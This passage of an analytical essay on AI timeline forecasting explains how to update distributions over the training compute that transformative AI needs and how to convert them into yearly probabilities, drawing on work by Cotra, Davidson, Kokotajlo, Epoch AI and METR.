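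The third reply, which answers the LessWrong commenter most directly, is that the framework does not need trials. It amounts to a distribution over the total input that AGI requires, and a forecaster can adopt that distribution without believing in trials. In the compute version, the distribution has the survival function c/(c + x), which has a start and a median but no first trial. Davidson argued that other reasonable distributions would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two if they reflected the same assumptions about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast the inputs will grow.

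He called the argument inconclusive and recognised one important exception. A distribution that singles out a particular period as unusually promising can give a very different answer. He thought nobody in 1956 could have justified such a distribution. Cotra uses comparisons with the brain to try to justify one that singles out particular levels of compute, so the factor of two does not apply to a forecaster who accepts those comparisons.

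## Where the removed probability goes

A forecaster who sets the probability of low compute requirements to zero and rescales the rest raises the probability of every remaining requirement by the same factor. If a requirement of 10^28 FLOP becomes 25% more probable, so does one of 10^40 FLOP. Raising them all equally is correct for some kinds of evidence but badly wrong for others.

### When equal rescaling is correct

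The Monty Hall puzzle, which Grünwald and Halpern (2014) discuss in *Updating Probabilities*, is a simple case in which equal rescaling fails. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3. Assuming he would have chosen between them at random, door 1 keeps half of its original one-third probability, and door 2 keeps all of its own. After rescaling, door 1 has a 33% chance and door 2 has 67%, so the contestant should switch. Deleting door 3 and rescaling the other two equally would wrongly give each a 50% chance.

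Equal rescaling is correct only if the observation was equally probable under every surviving hypothesis, meaning that the likelihood L(x) has the same value for every surviving compute requirement. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) notes that it holds automatically if the possible reports divide up the possibilities without overlapping. The host's reports in the Monty Hall problem overlap, because if the car is behind door 1, he can truthfully report a goat behind either door 2 or door 3.

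Under a hard cut, the absence of TAI meets the condition for equal rescaling. With the frontier at 10^27 FLOP, TAI would already exist if it required less compute than that, and would not if it required more. The absence of TAI is therefore equally likely under every surviving requirement, so the survivors' probabilities should all grow by the same factor. A gradual likelihood, such as Cotra's or Epoch AI's, does not meet the condition, because L differs among the survivors. Equal rescaling can also fail if the forecaster learns more than the absence of TAI, such as why the runs fell short.

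### The dispute over 12 orders of magnitude

Forecasters have argued about rescaling mainly at the high end of the distribution. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that computers had become 10^12 times faster in 2016, so that the developers of AlphaStar could have used 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. He described five projects that they or others might have tried with the ideas of the time. One would train a brain-sized model on thousands of video games, and another would simulate the evolution of intelligent animals in a planet-sized virtual world. He thought there was a 90% chance that the faster computers would have led to TAI by the end of 2020. Under Cotra's distribution, there was only about a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough.

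Kokotajlo did not expect anyone to have 10^35 FLOP soon, but he cared about that threshold because moving probability from above it to below it could also raise the chance of TAI at much lower levels of compute. He estimated that someone who raised Cotra's probability below 10^35 from 50% to 80% should expect TAI about ten years earlier than she did. This assumes the extra probability spreads over the whole range below 10^35. If it all went to the top three orders of magnitude of that range, the chance of TAI in the near future would not change.

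In the discussion under *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a reviewer questioned the assumption, objecting that showing a trillion dollars would pay for a project gives no reason to think a million would. Kokotajlo answered that one should delete the falsified hypotheses and rescale the others, "preserving their relative strengths". In his example, someone thinks a local bridge will need anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel, then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. He said that person should raise the chances of 10^2 and 10^3 tons as well as those of 10^4 and 10^5.

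Another participant replied that this works only if the evidence is equally likely under each remaining possibility, and gave the example of a game with two fair coins. The player scores 1 if coin A lands heads, 2 if A lands tails and B heads, and 3 if both land tails. Someone then looks at coin B and sees heads, which rules out a score of 3.

| Score | Before | Rescaling the scores equally | Correct answer |
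|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A heads) | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 (A tails, B heads) | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 (both tails) | 25% | 0% | 0% |

How coin B landed is no evidence about coin A, so the chance that A landed heads stays at 50%. All the probability from a score of 3 therefore goes to a score of 2.

Kokotajlo pointed out that Bayes' rule still works once the hypotheses are fully spelled out. A score of 1 covers two outcomes, both coins landing heads or A heads and B tails, each with a 25% chance. Seeing heads on coin B rules out the second of these and the outcome with two tails. The two remaining outcomes started at 25% each, so rescaling them equally gives 50% each.

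This answers the mathematical question but not the practical one, because two people can rule out the same score and still need different updates. If a friend who has seen both coins is asked only whether the score is 3, and truthfully answers no, the correct chances are 67% and 33%. A forecaster has to know what the evidence was as well as which requirements it excluded.

Where the probability removed by Kokotajlo's argument should go depends on why 10^35 FLOP would be enough. The other participant thought that transformative AI within the next few orders of magnitude of compute would mostly depend on surprises, such as techniques that work unexpectedly well together. An argument that huge amounts of compute would succeed by straightforward means is little evidence about such surprises, so he concluded that low requirements should become more probable, but by less than equal rescaling implies.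 Kokotajlo thought they should gain more than that, because the case for 12 extra orders of magnitude being enough is almost as strong for 11 or 10, and so also removes some probability from requirements just below 10^35 FLOP.

Kokotajlo also argued that anyone who gives 80% to 12 extra OOM but only 20% to six must think that 11 is far more likely to be the answer than 13, which he found overconfident. This is a good objection, but it applies to any steep distribution, however the forecaster arrived at it. He conceded, in a point that resembles the Monty Hall puzzle, that his decision to write about 12 OOM instead of six was some evidence that six would not be enough, since he would presumably have made the stronger claim if he could have defended it.

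### Two routes to transformative AI

The same reasoning applies to the low end of the distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to the view that current methods scale, and spreads this evenly over requirements from 10^23 to 10^33 FLOP. The forecaster gives the other 50% to the view that TAI needs new ideas, and spreads it evenly from 10^27 to 10^47 FLOP because searching for those ideas could take a lot of compute. The first view adds 5% to each order of magnitude in its range, and the second adds 2.5%.

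The frontier then moves from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP without TAI. A hard cut removes 20 percentage points, all from the view that current methods scale. That view keeps 30 of the remaining 80 points, so its probability falls from 50% to 37.5%. But the chance of TAI in the next OOM rises from 5% to 7.5/80, or about 9.4%. The next OOM now includes 2.5 points from the view that new ideas are needed, on top of the original 5. Rescaling to the remaining 80 points accounts for the rest of the increase.

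| Frontier (FLOP) | Probability that current methods scale | Chance of TAI in the next OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10^27 | 38% | 9.4% |
| 10^30 | 26% | 13.0% |
| 10^32 | 12% | 17.6% |
| 10^33 | 0% | 7.1% |

As compute grows without producing transformative AI, the forecaster loses confidence in current methods but gives each next order of magnitude a higher chance of being enough, until the frontier reaches 10^33 FLOP. At that point current methods have failed over their whole range, and the chance for the next order of magnitude drops by more than half. Under a single distribution, failure can therefore raise the chance for the next step at some compute levels and lower it at others.

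Rescaling each view separately would give the wrong answer. If the forecaster kept both views at 50% when the frontier reached 10^27, each of the six OOM remaining for current methods would get 8.3%, and the chance for the next OOM would be 10.8% instead of 9.4%. Cotra avoided this mistake by reweighting her biological anchors, and Davidson did the same with his hyperprior.

### Requirements that nobody can reach

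A forecaster usually sets some probability aside for requirements so high that developers could not meet them this century. Failed runs also increase this probability. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyses the same pattern in everyday searches. In one example, a lost letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it, and a 20% chance of being somewhere else.

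Let n be the number of drawers and d the initial chance that the letter is in the desk. After i empty drawers,

chance that the letter is in the desk = d(n − i)/(n − id),

chance that it is in the next drawer = d/(n − id).

After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 67%, and the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. Falk and colleagues note that both changes occur whenever the searcher is unsure that the object is in the search area and every place in that area is equally likely to hold it at the start.

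The log-uniform distribution in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy puts 4% of the probability in each of 20 orders of magnitude of compute and the other 20% above them. When the frontier reaches 10^27 FLOP without TAI, a hard cut removes 24%, and the forecaster divides the remaining probabilities by 0.76 so that they sum to 1.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
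|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 to 10^27 | 24% | 0% | −24.0 |
| 10^27 to 10^30 | 12% | 15.8% | +3.8 |
| 10^30 to 10^41 | 44% | 57.9% | +13.9 |
| Above 10^41 | 20% | 26.3% | +6.3 |

More of the removed probability goes to requirements above 10^41 FLOP than to the next three orders of magnitude. The chance of TAI in the next order of magnitude still rises, from 4% at the start to 5.3%. But if developers could never get beyond 10^30 FLOP, their chance of ever reaching the requirement would have fallen from 36% to 16%. A forecaster can therefore be right to raise the probability that the next large run produces TAI while lowering the probability that scaling ever does.

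The absence of TAI at 10^27 FLOP makes a requirement above 10^41 more likely. If the requirement is above 10^41, TAI was certain to be absent at 10^27, whereas if it is between 10^21 and 10^41, the chance of absence was only 70%. The probability of a requirement above 10^41 should therefore rise from its initial 20%. Any probability assigned to AGI being impossible should rise for the same reason.

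But other evidence can easily outweigh the increase. An observation about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as likely if the requirement lies below 10^41 FLOP as if it lies above would bring the top share back to 20%. The capabilities of the models trained so far might well be evidence of that strength.

### What the bare fact of absence leaves out

All these calculations use only the fact that no past training run has produced TAI. Davidson left out other evidence so that forecasters could add it later. A forecaster who never adds it discards most of what developers have learned. The update would be the same whether a frontier model could complete hours of skilled work unaided or failed at everything, although these results suggest very different things about how much more compute TAI needs.

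In the example with current methods and new ideas, the frontier might be at 10^27 FLOP without TAI having arrived. If current methods scale, the forecaster would expect a 60% chance that models at that level can do hours of skilled work, compared with only 20% if TAI needs new ideas.

| What the forecaster knows about the models | Probability that current methods scale | Chance of TAI in the next OOM |
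|---|---|---|
| Only that they are not TAI | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| They do hours of skilled work | 64% | 12.5% |
| They do not | 23% | 7.7% |

Before looking at the models, the forecaster gives a 35% chance that they can do the work and a 65% chance that they cannot. Weighted by those chances, 12.5% and 7.7% average to 9.4%. The estimate based on absence alone is therefore reasonable for someone with no other evidence, but almost no forecasters are in that position. Capable models would probably also make requirements just above the frontier more likely relative to those several OOM higher, which would further raise the chance for the next OOM.

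### Time horizons as evidence

METR's time horizons are one of the best-known measures of what models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with 50% success. According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people on a set of tasks, paid them extra for speed or success, gave them up to eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to 12 language models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

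METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, nearly 5,000 times as long as for GPT-2. An update based only on the absence of transformative AI counts both models as failures and distinguishes them only by how much compute they used. But an increase that large would have been surprising if current methods had been near their limit at GPT-2's level, so it favours the view that they scale.

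However, the measurements are imprecise. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 to 350 minutes. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, though the models had not changed. With horizons doubling that fast, any single measurement of the frontier is soon out of date.

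Even with a precise measure of a model's horizon, a forecaster has to judge how long a horizon TAI would require, and no one has seen a transformative system to measure. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take six doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take nine and a half. Even these horizons may not be enough, because a model that succeeds half the time on software tasks could still have serious weaknesses in other work.

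The forecaster also has to judge how horizons relate to compute, because better algorithms and training methods can lengthen horizons without a larger training run. For example, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* says recent growth suggests AGI within a median of three years, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. When METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research, it considered the model's horizon and also whether its design or training had changed in ways that mattered for that risk.

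Doubt about these links weakens the evidence but does not make it worthless. In the example with 60% and 20%, suppose there is a 50% chance that long horizons have nothing to do with how close TAI is, and that the forecaster would then expect them with 40% probability whether or not current methods scale. The 60% becomes 50%, and the 20% becomes 30%. Seeing models with long horizons then raises the probability that current methods scale from 37.5% to 50%, rather than to 64%. The probability of TAI in the next OOM rises from 9.4% to 10.8%, rather than to 12.5%.

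## From a distribution over compute to a yearly probability

A 10% chance of transformative AI in the next order of magnitude of compute means about a 10% chance this year if the largest training run grows tenfold in a year, but only about 1% a year if that growth takes a decade.

Let x_old be the logarithm of the frontier at the start of the year and x_new its logarithm at the end. If TAI has not arrived by the start of the year,

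chance of TAI this year = 1 − S(x_new)/S(x_old).

The ratio is the share of the remaining probability that lies above the new frontier. If the hazard rate hardly changes over the year, the yearly probability is close to the hazard rate per OOM times the number of OOMs gained.

To get Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036, Epoch AI's visual guide to his report multiplies the chances of getting through each year from 2022 to 2036 without AGI, then subtracts the product from one. A constant 5% chance of TAI each year gives a 40% chance over ten years, not 50%, because each year's 5% applies only if TAI has not already arrived.

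### Three shapes at three frontiers

The table below compares Davidson's log-uniform distribution (the even spread) and his evolutionary anchor (failed trials) with a bell curve.

The bell curve comes from Barnett, who helped develop the Direct Approach. In 2023 he said his own distribution was centred on about 10^32 FLOP using that year's algorithms and had a standard deviation of about three OOM. A critic thought about 10^29 FLOP, four OOM beyond GPT-4, was more reasonable. Barnett replied that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was perhaps three OOM, including better algorithms, so his centre was only about 2.3 more such steps beyond GPT-4.

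| Frontier (FLOP) | Even spread, hazard per OOM | Failed trials, hazard per OOM | Bell curve, hazard per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 4.3% | 4.5% | 0.15% |
| 10^25 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 10^27 | 5.3% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

At 10^23 FLOP, the highest hazard is 30 times the lowest. At 10^27 FLOP, the highest and lowest are within two percentage points of each other, but only because the bell curve's hazard, which is still rising, is in that range at that point. It reaches 14% at 10^30 FLOP and 27% at 10^32 FLOP.

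Davidson's distributions are for AGI and Barnett's is for TAI, so the table compares shapes and not rival forecasts of the same event.

### Why one hazard rises and another falls

Passing a compute level without TAI always lowers S(x), the bottom of the fraction f(x)/S(x), which pushes the hazard up. But the frontier has also moved to a different part of the distribution, where the density may be higher or lower. Between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, the two effects multiply as follows:

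| Distribution | Effect of the change in density | Effect of rescaling | Change in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | × 1.00 | × 1.11 | × 1.11 |
| Failed trials | × 0.85 | × 1.08 | × 0.92 |
| Bell curve | × 3.79 | × 1.04 | × 3.94 |

With the even spread, the density stays the same, so the whole increase comes from rescaling. The density falls with failed trials, and rescaling only partly offsets the drop.

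Almost all of the increase in the bell curve's hazard comes from the frontier getting closer to 10^32 FLOP. Someone with Barnett's view in 2023 gave less than a 5% chance that 10^27 FLOP would be enough, so they learned very little when it wasn't. They could have predicted nearly the whole increase.

A bell curve also has a thin upper tail, so its hazard always rises with compute. A forecaster who thinks that more compute may never be enough will find this hard to accept. If the forecaster assigns that possibility a 20% probability and scales the curve down to 80%, the hazard peaks at about 21% per OOM near 10^34 FLOP and then declines.

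### From orders of magnitude to years

Suppose that the frontier is at 10^27 FLOP and that all three distributions refer to current algorithms. The second assumption is a simplification, because Barnett's distribution was for 2023 algorithms, and correcting for the base year would change the results. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that training compute has recently grown 5x a year, or 0.70 OOM. In a separate analysis of the length of training runs, Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which adds 0.48 OOM.

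| Growth in one year | Even spread | Failed trials | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x physical compute (0.70 OOM) | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 5x physical compute and 3x algorithms (1.18 OOM) | 6.2% | 4.3% | 5.6% |

Including algorithmic progress makes the year's step about two-thirds larger, but it nearly doubles the chance under the bell curve because the hazard rises during the year. Multiplying the hazard by the OOM gained is exact for the even spread but underestimates the chance for the bell curve, giving 4.1% instead of 5.6%.

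The pace of algorithmic progress is the less certain of the two growth rates. Epoch AI's interval is 2x to 6x a year. Across that range, the yearly chance is 5.3% to 7.8% for the even spread, 3.7% to 5.4% for failed trials, and 4.6% to 7.6% for the bell curve. Changing the centre of the bell curve has a larger effect. Moving it from 10^32 to the 10^29 FLOP that Barnett's critic preferred raises the yearly chance from 5.6% to 19%.

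The distributions give similar probabilities of TAI for the coming year but very different ones over longer periods. If growth continued at 1.18 OOM a year for five years, the chance of TAI in that time would be 31% with the even spread, 18% with failed trials and 60% with the bell curve. A forecaster therefore can't choose between the distributions by asking which gives a sensible number for next year.

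### Why growth in compute may slow

Recent growth in training compute depends on trends that cannot all continue, including longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. On current trends, runs will reach about nine months around 2027, and beyond that length a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. If physical compute grows 5x a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 3.6x a year once runs stopped getting longer, though developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

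The time needed to build infrastructure also limits growth in compute. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but building a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's article on lead times estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow the whole sequence. The article estimates that a developer that would otherwise have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 gets one around 2035, which roughly halves the growth rate over the decade. Training runs could keep growing faster than the total stock for a year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

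Money is the hardest limit on growth in training compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, compares the systems used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for 2026 and finds that raw computing speed grew about 3.55x a year. Only about 1.4x a year came from more computing speed per dollar, and the rest came from rising budgets. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the post calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it argues developers could not raise unless AI had become far more capable. Once budgets stopped rising, growth would fall to 1.4x a year. The computing speed of training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

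Commenters on the post thought the later slowdown might be milder. One modelled chip production instead of budgets and got growth of about 1.56x a year. Chip makers' profit margins might also shrink, but the post's author calculated that this would save less than three of the 22 years.

Compute spending showed no sign of slowing by November 2026. It was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But the total computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing only about 2.5x a year. A training run that grows 5x a year must therefore double its share of new chips each year, which cannot continue for long.

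### What a slowdown does to the yearly chance

If compute slows, algorithms may slow with it, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled algorithmic efficiency A as a product of experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

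They applied the model to METR's time horizons, using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

The table shows what different slowdowns would do to the yearly chance of TAI with the frontier at 10^27 FLOP.

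| Physical compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | OOM a year | Even spread | Failed trials | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 1.18 | 6.2% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| 3.6x (runs stop getting longer) | 3x | 1.03 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| 2.2x (growth halves) | 1.7x | 0.59 | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 1.4x (budgets stop rising) | 3x | 0.62 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 1.4x (budgets stop rising) | 1.3x | 0.25 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

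When budgets stop rising, the yearly chance of transformative AI roughly halves if algorithms keep improving at the old rate. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the chance falls by about 80%. So the link between compute and algorithms matters more than the exact date when spending levels off.

The evidence for a link that strong is limited. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, which they acknowledge is contestable. METR's finding that AI's help with research sped up progress at Anthropic, without faster growth in training compute, counts against that assumption. Estimates of the delay also differ. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth within months, but one commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress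 would take two or three years to fall by half.

A slowdown in the growth of effective compute spreads the same total chance of TAI between two levels of compute over more years. From 10^27 to 10^30 effective FLOP, that chance is 16% with the even spread, 10% with failed trials and 21% with the bell curve. That increase in compute takes about two and a half years at 1.18 OOM a year and twelve years at 0.25 OOM a year.

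In these figures, the requirement is a threshold. In Epoch AI's arrival-rate model, by contrast, a year at 10^27 FLOP would have a 12% chance of success with a requirement of 10^30 FLOP, even if the frontier never moved. Forecasters who think luck and experimentation matter at a fixed level of compute should therefore expect a slowdown to lower the yearly chance by less than the table shows.

### Yearly hazards in published forecasts

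Most forecasters publish cumulative probabilities by date. If a forecaster gives probability P_a by year a and P_b by a later year b, the average yearly hazard between them is

1 − [(1 − P_b)/(1 − P_a)]^(1/(b − a)).

The yearly probability is the chance that TAI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. It differs from the probability per year as seen from the date of the forecast, which is (P_b − P_a)/(b − a), where P_a and P_b are the probabilities that TAI arrives by years a and b. The 2023 forecast from Epoch AI's model gives a 10% probability of TAI by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

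| Period | Probability per year, seen from 2023 | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 9.4% | 14% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.1% | 1% |

From 2030 to 2050, the hazard, or the yearly probability of TAI given that it hasn't yet arrived, is 5%. That is more than three times the 1.4% yearly probability seen from 2023, because there is a 57% chance that TAI will already have arrived by 2030. Someone planning in 2023 might want the 1.4% figure, but they would want the hazard if they were in 2035 and TAI still hadn't arrived.

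A hazard of 14% is much higher than the 5.6% that the bell curve gives for the year after 10^27 FLOP, mostly because the two figures cover periods of different lengths. If compute and algorithms together keep growing at 1.18 OOM a year, the bell curve's yearly chance rises quickly and averages about 17% over five years.

The fall to 5% and then 1% happens because Epoch AI caps both spending on a single training run and the total gain from better algorithms. The spending cap is a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46% and a middle value of about 0.14%, or some $165 billion. Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and roughly triples each year at the middle of Epoch AI's range for growth, so it would reach that cap around 2030. After that, it can grow only as fast as the world economy.

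The other cause is selection. Simulations with low requirements or fast growth reach TAI early. By 2050, most of the simulations still without TAI have requirements that developers can barely meet, if at all.

Other forecasts imply quite different paths. The cumulative probabilities in the table come from Epoch AI's comparison of published timelines, which also includes a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts and a forecast for whole brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain.

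| Forecast | Yearly hazard, 2030 to 2050 | Yearly hazard, 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| AI Impacts survey | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Davidson | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Whole brain emulation | 1.4% | 3.6% |

Whole brain emulation has the only rising hazard in the table, because its forecast probability is only 25% by 2050 but 88% by 2100. Davidson's hazards are the lowest, at about a tenth of Cotra's. His 8% probability of AGI by 2036 works out to about 0.5% a year.

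Cotra's 2020 hazards depend heavily on her growth assumptions. According to Astral Codex Ten, she was close on spending and the price of compute but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. With the frontier at 10^27 FLOP, her assumed total growth of 0.4 OOM a year would give yearly hazards of 2.1% for the even spread, 1.5% for failed trials and 1.6% for the bell curve. Each is less than 40% of what the same distribution gives at the recent pace of growth.

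### Cotra's 2022 dates and the spending boom

In 2022 Cotra revised her dates to 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had moved them earlier partly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be transformative enough. The yearly hazards these dates imply are strikingly uneven:

| Period | Probability per year, seen from 2022 | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
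| 2022 to 2026 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Readers questioned both drops. One called it "really weird" to give 10% by 2026 and then only 5% over the next four years, and said the forecast would be more coherent if the 10% applied to about 2028. Another suggested lowering the figure for 2026 to 5%. Either change removes the first drop, since the hazard then rises from under 2% a year to nearly 3% by 2030. A third reader noted that the probability per year falls from 3.75% before 2040 to 1% afterwards, and said they would expect much more than a 20% chance of TAI in the 2040s if it had not arrived by 2040.

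There is no obvious reason for TAI to be less likely to arrive in the late 2020s than in the years on either side, although the dates are mathematically coherent, because any cumulative probabilities that never fall describe a valid distribution. The drop after 2040 is a little less steep than it first appears. Seen from 2022, the probability per year falls by a factor of 3.75, but the hazard falls by a factor of only 2.9. The rest of the drop reflects the chance that TAI has already arrived. If the hazard had stayed at 6.3% through the 2040s, the probability of TAI by 2050 would have been 74% instead of 60%.

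Cotra conceded that the numbers might shift if she thought about them more, but she defended the general pattern. Spending on large training runs was rising quickly from a low base, so each year of the boom covered a wide new range of compute levels. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets. Compute would then grow more slowly, and so would the probability of TAI. The reader who had raised the point agreed that growth would slow eventually, but answered that the drop at 2040 makes sense only for someone who is fairly sure when the slowdown will happen. Uncertainty about the date would spread the decline over many years.

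The yearly conversion supports Cotra's general argument. With the bell curve, a starting point of 10^27 FLOP and growth of 1.18 OOM a year, the chance of TAI is 5.6% in the first year and 9.7% in the second. In the third year, it is 15% if growth continues, but 2.8% if budgets stop rising after the second year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion. In the slowdown, the hazard per OOM still rises, but developers cover so few OOM that the chance per year falls sharply. With the even spread, the same slowdown reduces the chance from 6.6% in the second year to 1.5% in the third.

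The same reasoning counts against the years Cotra chose. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Not all of that pays for training, but spending has reached the tens of billions far sooner than she expected. If the boom ends around 2029 or 2030, the yearly probability should be highest just before then, where her forecast dips, rather than from 2036 to 2040. In 2022, one reader suggested keeping the high figure for 2026 because the trends in compute might reach their limits early.

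The hazard might also stay high after spending levels off. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projects that compute growth will start slowing about four years after it was written. On the trend it uses, AI would be completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability at about the same time, and automation might then speed up AI research substantially. Faster algorithmic progress would offset some or all of the slowdown in compute.

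### Updating a dated forecast

A forecast by date needs its own update when the early years pass without TAI. Epoch AI's model gave 10% by 2025 and 57% by 2030. If TAI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the probability by 2030 becomes

(57% − 10%)/(100% − 10%) = 52%.

The median moves from 2029 to 2030. With the average hazard of 14%, another year without TAI lowers the probability of TAI by 2030 to about 45% at the end of 2026. It also moves the median to about 2032, because more than half of the remaining probability then lies beyond 2030, where the hazard is much lower.

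So a forecaster can raise the chance per OOM after a failure and still lower the probability for a fixed date. The years that have passed no longer add to the probability for 2030, and in this model the remaining years do not make up for them.

The 52% is only a rough update because it leaves out the growth in spending and algorithms observed in those years. Some of Epoch AI's simulations reached TAI by 2025 because the requirement was low, and others because spending or algorithms grew unusually fast. Deleting all of them makes fast growth look less likely, even though developers' actual spending is now fairly well known. It would be better to put the observed growth into the model first, then delete the compute requirements that actual training runs should already have met.

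Compute may also become sufficient before TAI arrives. In 2023, Barnett thought TAI would probably arrive within about 15 years if no major disaster or other substantial delay intervened. After allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that his model was wrong, he put his overall median 20 to 30 years away. A forecaster who expects such delays should not treat every year in which the frontier advances without TAI as a full test of whether the new compute level is sufficient.

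## How the distributions shift as training runs grow from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP

The largest known training run grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, between AlphaStar in 2019 and the language model Grok 4 in 2025. In physical FLOP, developers have now covered almost the whole range, from 10^23 to 10^27, over which Cotra phased out the evidence in 2020. How much probability this removes depends more on how fast algorithms have improved than on the exact size of the largest run.

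### The record of training runs

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | log10(FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | about 10^23 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.3 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 |

The last three figures are third-party estimates. Epoch AI calculated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the training time, and grades the result as low-precision. It is more confident in its figure for xAI's Grok-3. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. An error of 5x is 0.7 OOM, about as much as frontier training compute grows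 in a year.

The method fails for reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for several leading models of 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there may have been a training run larger than the largest known one. Epoch AI thinks all three of these models exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, that interval implies an increase of 3.0 to 3.9 orders of magnitude. The actual increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was 3.2. Most of the growth has come from bigger budgets, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs have grown 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x, which multiply to 5.2x.

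However, the largest documented training run has hardly grown since early 2025. Grok 4 used about 9% more compute than Grok-3, and in 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. If growth had continued at 4x to 6x a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 4 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Either developers have done much larger runs that outsiders can't measure, or the largest runs have stopped growing at the old rate.

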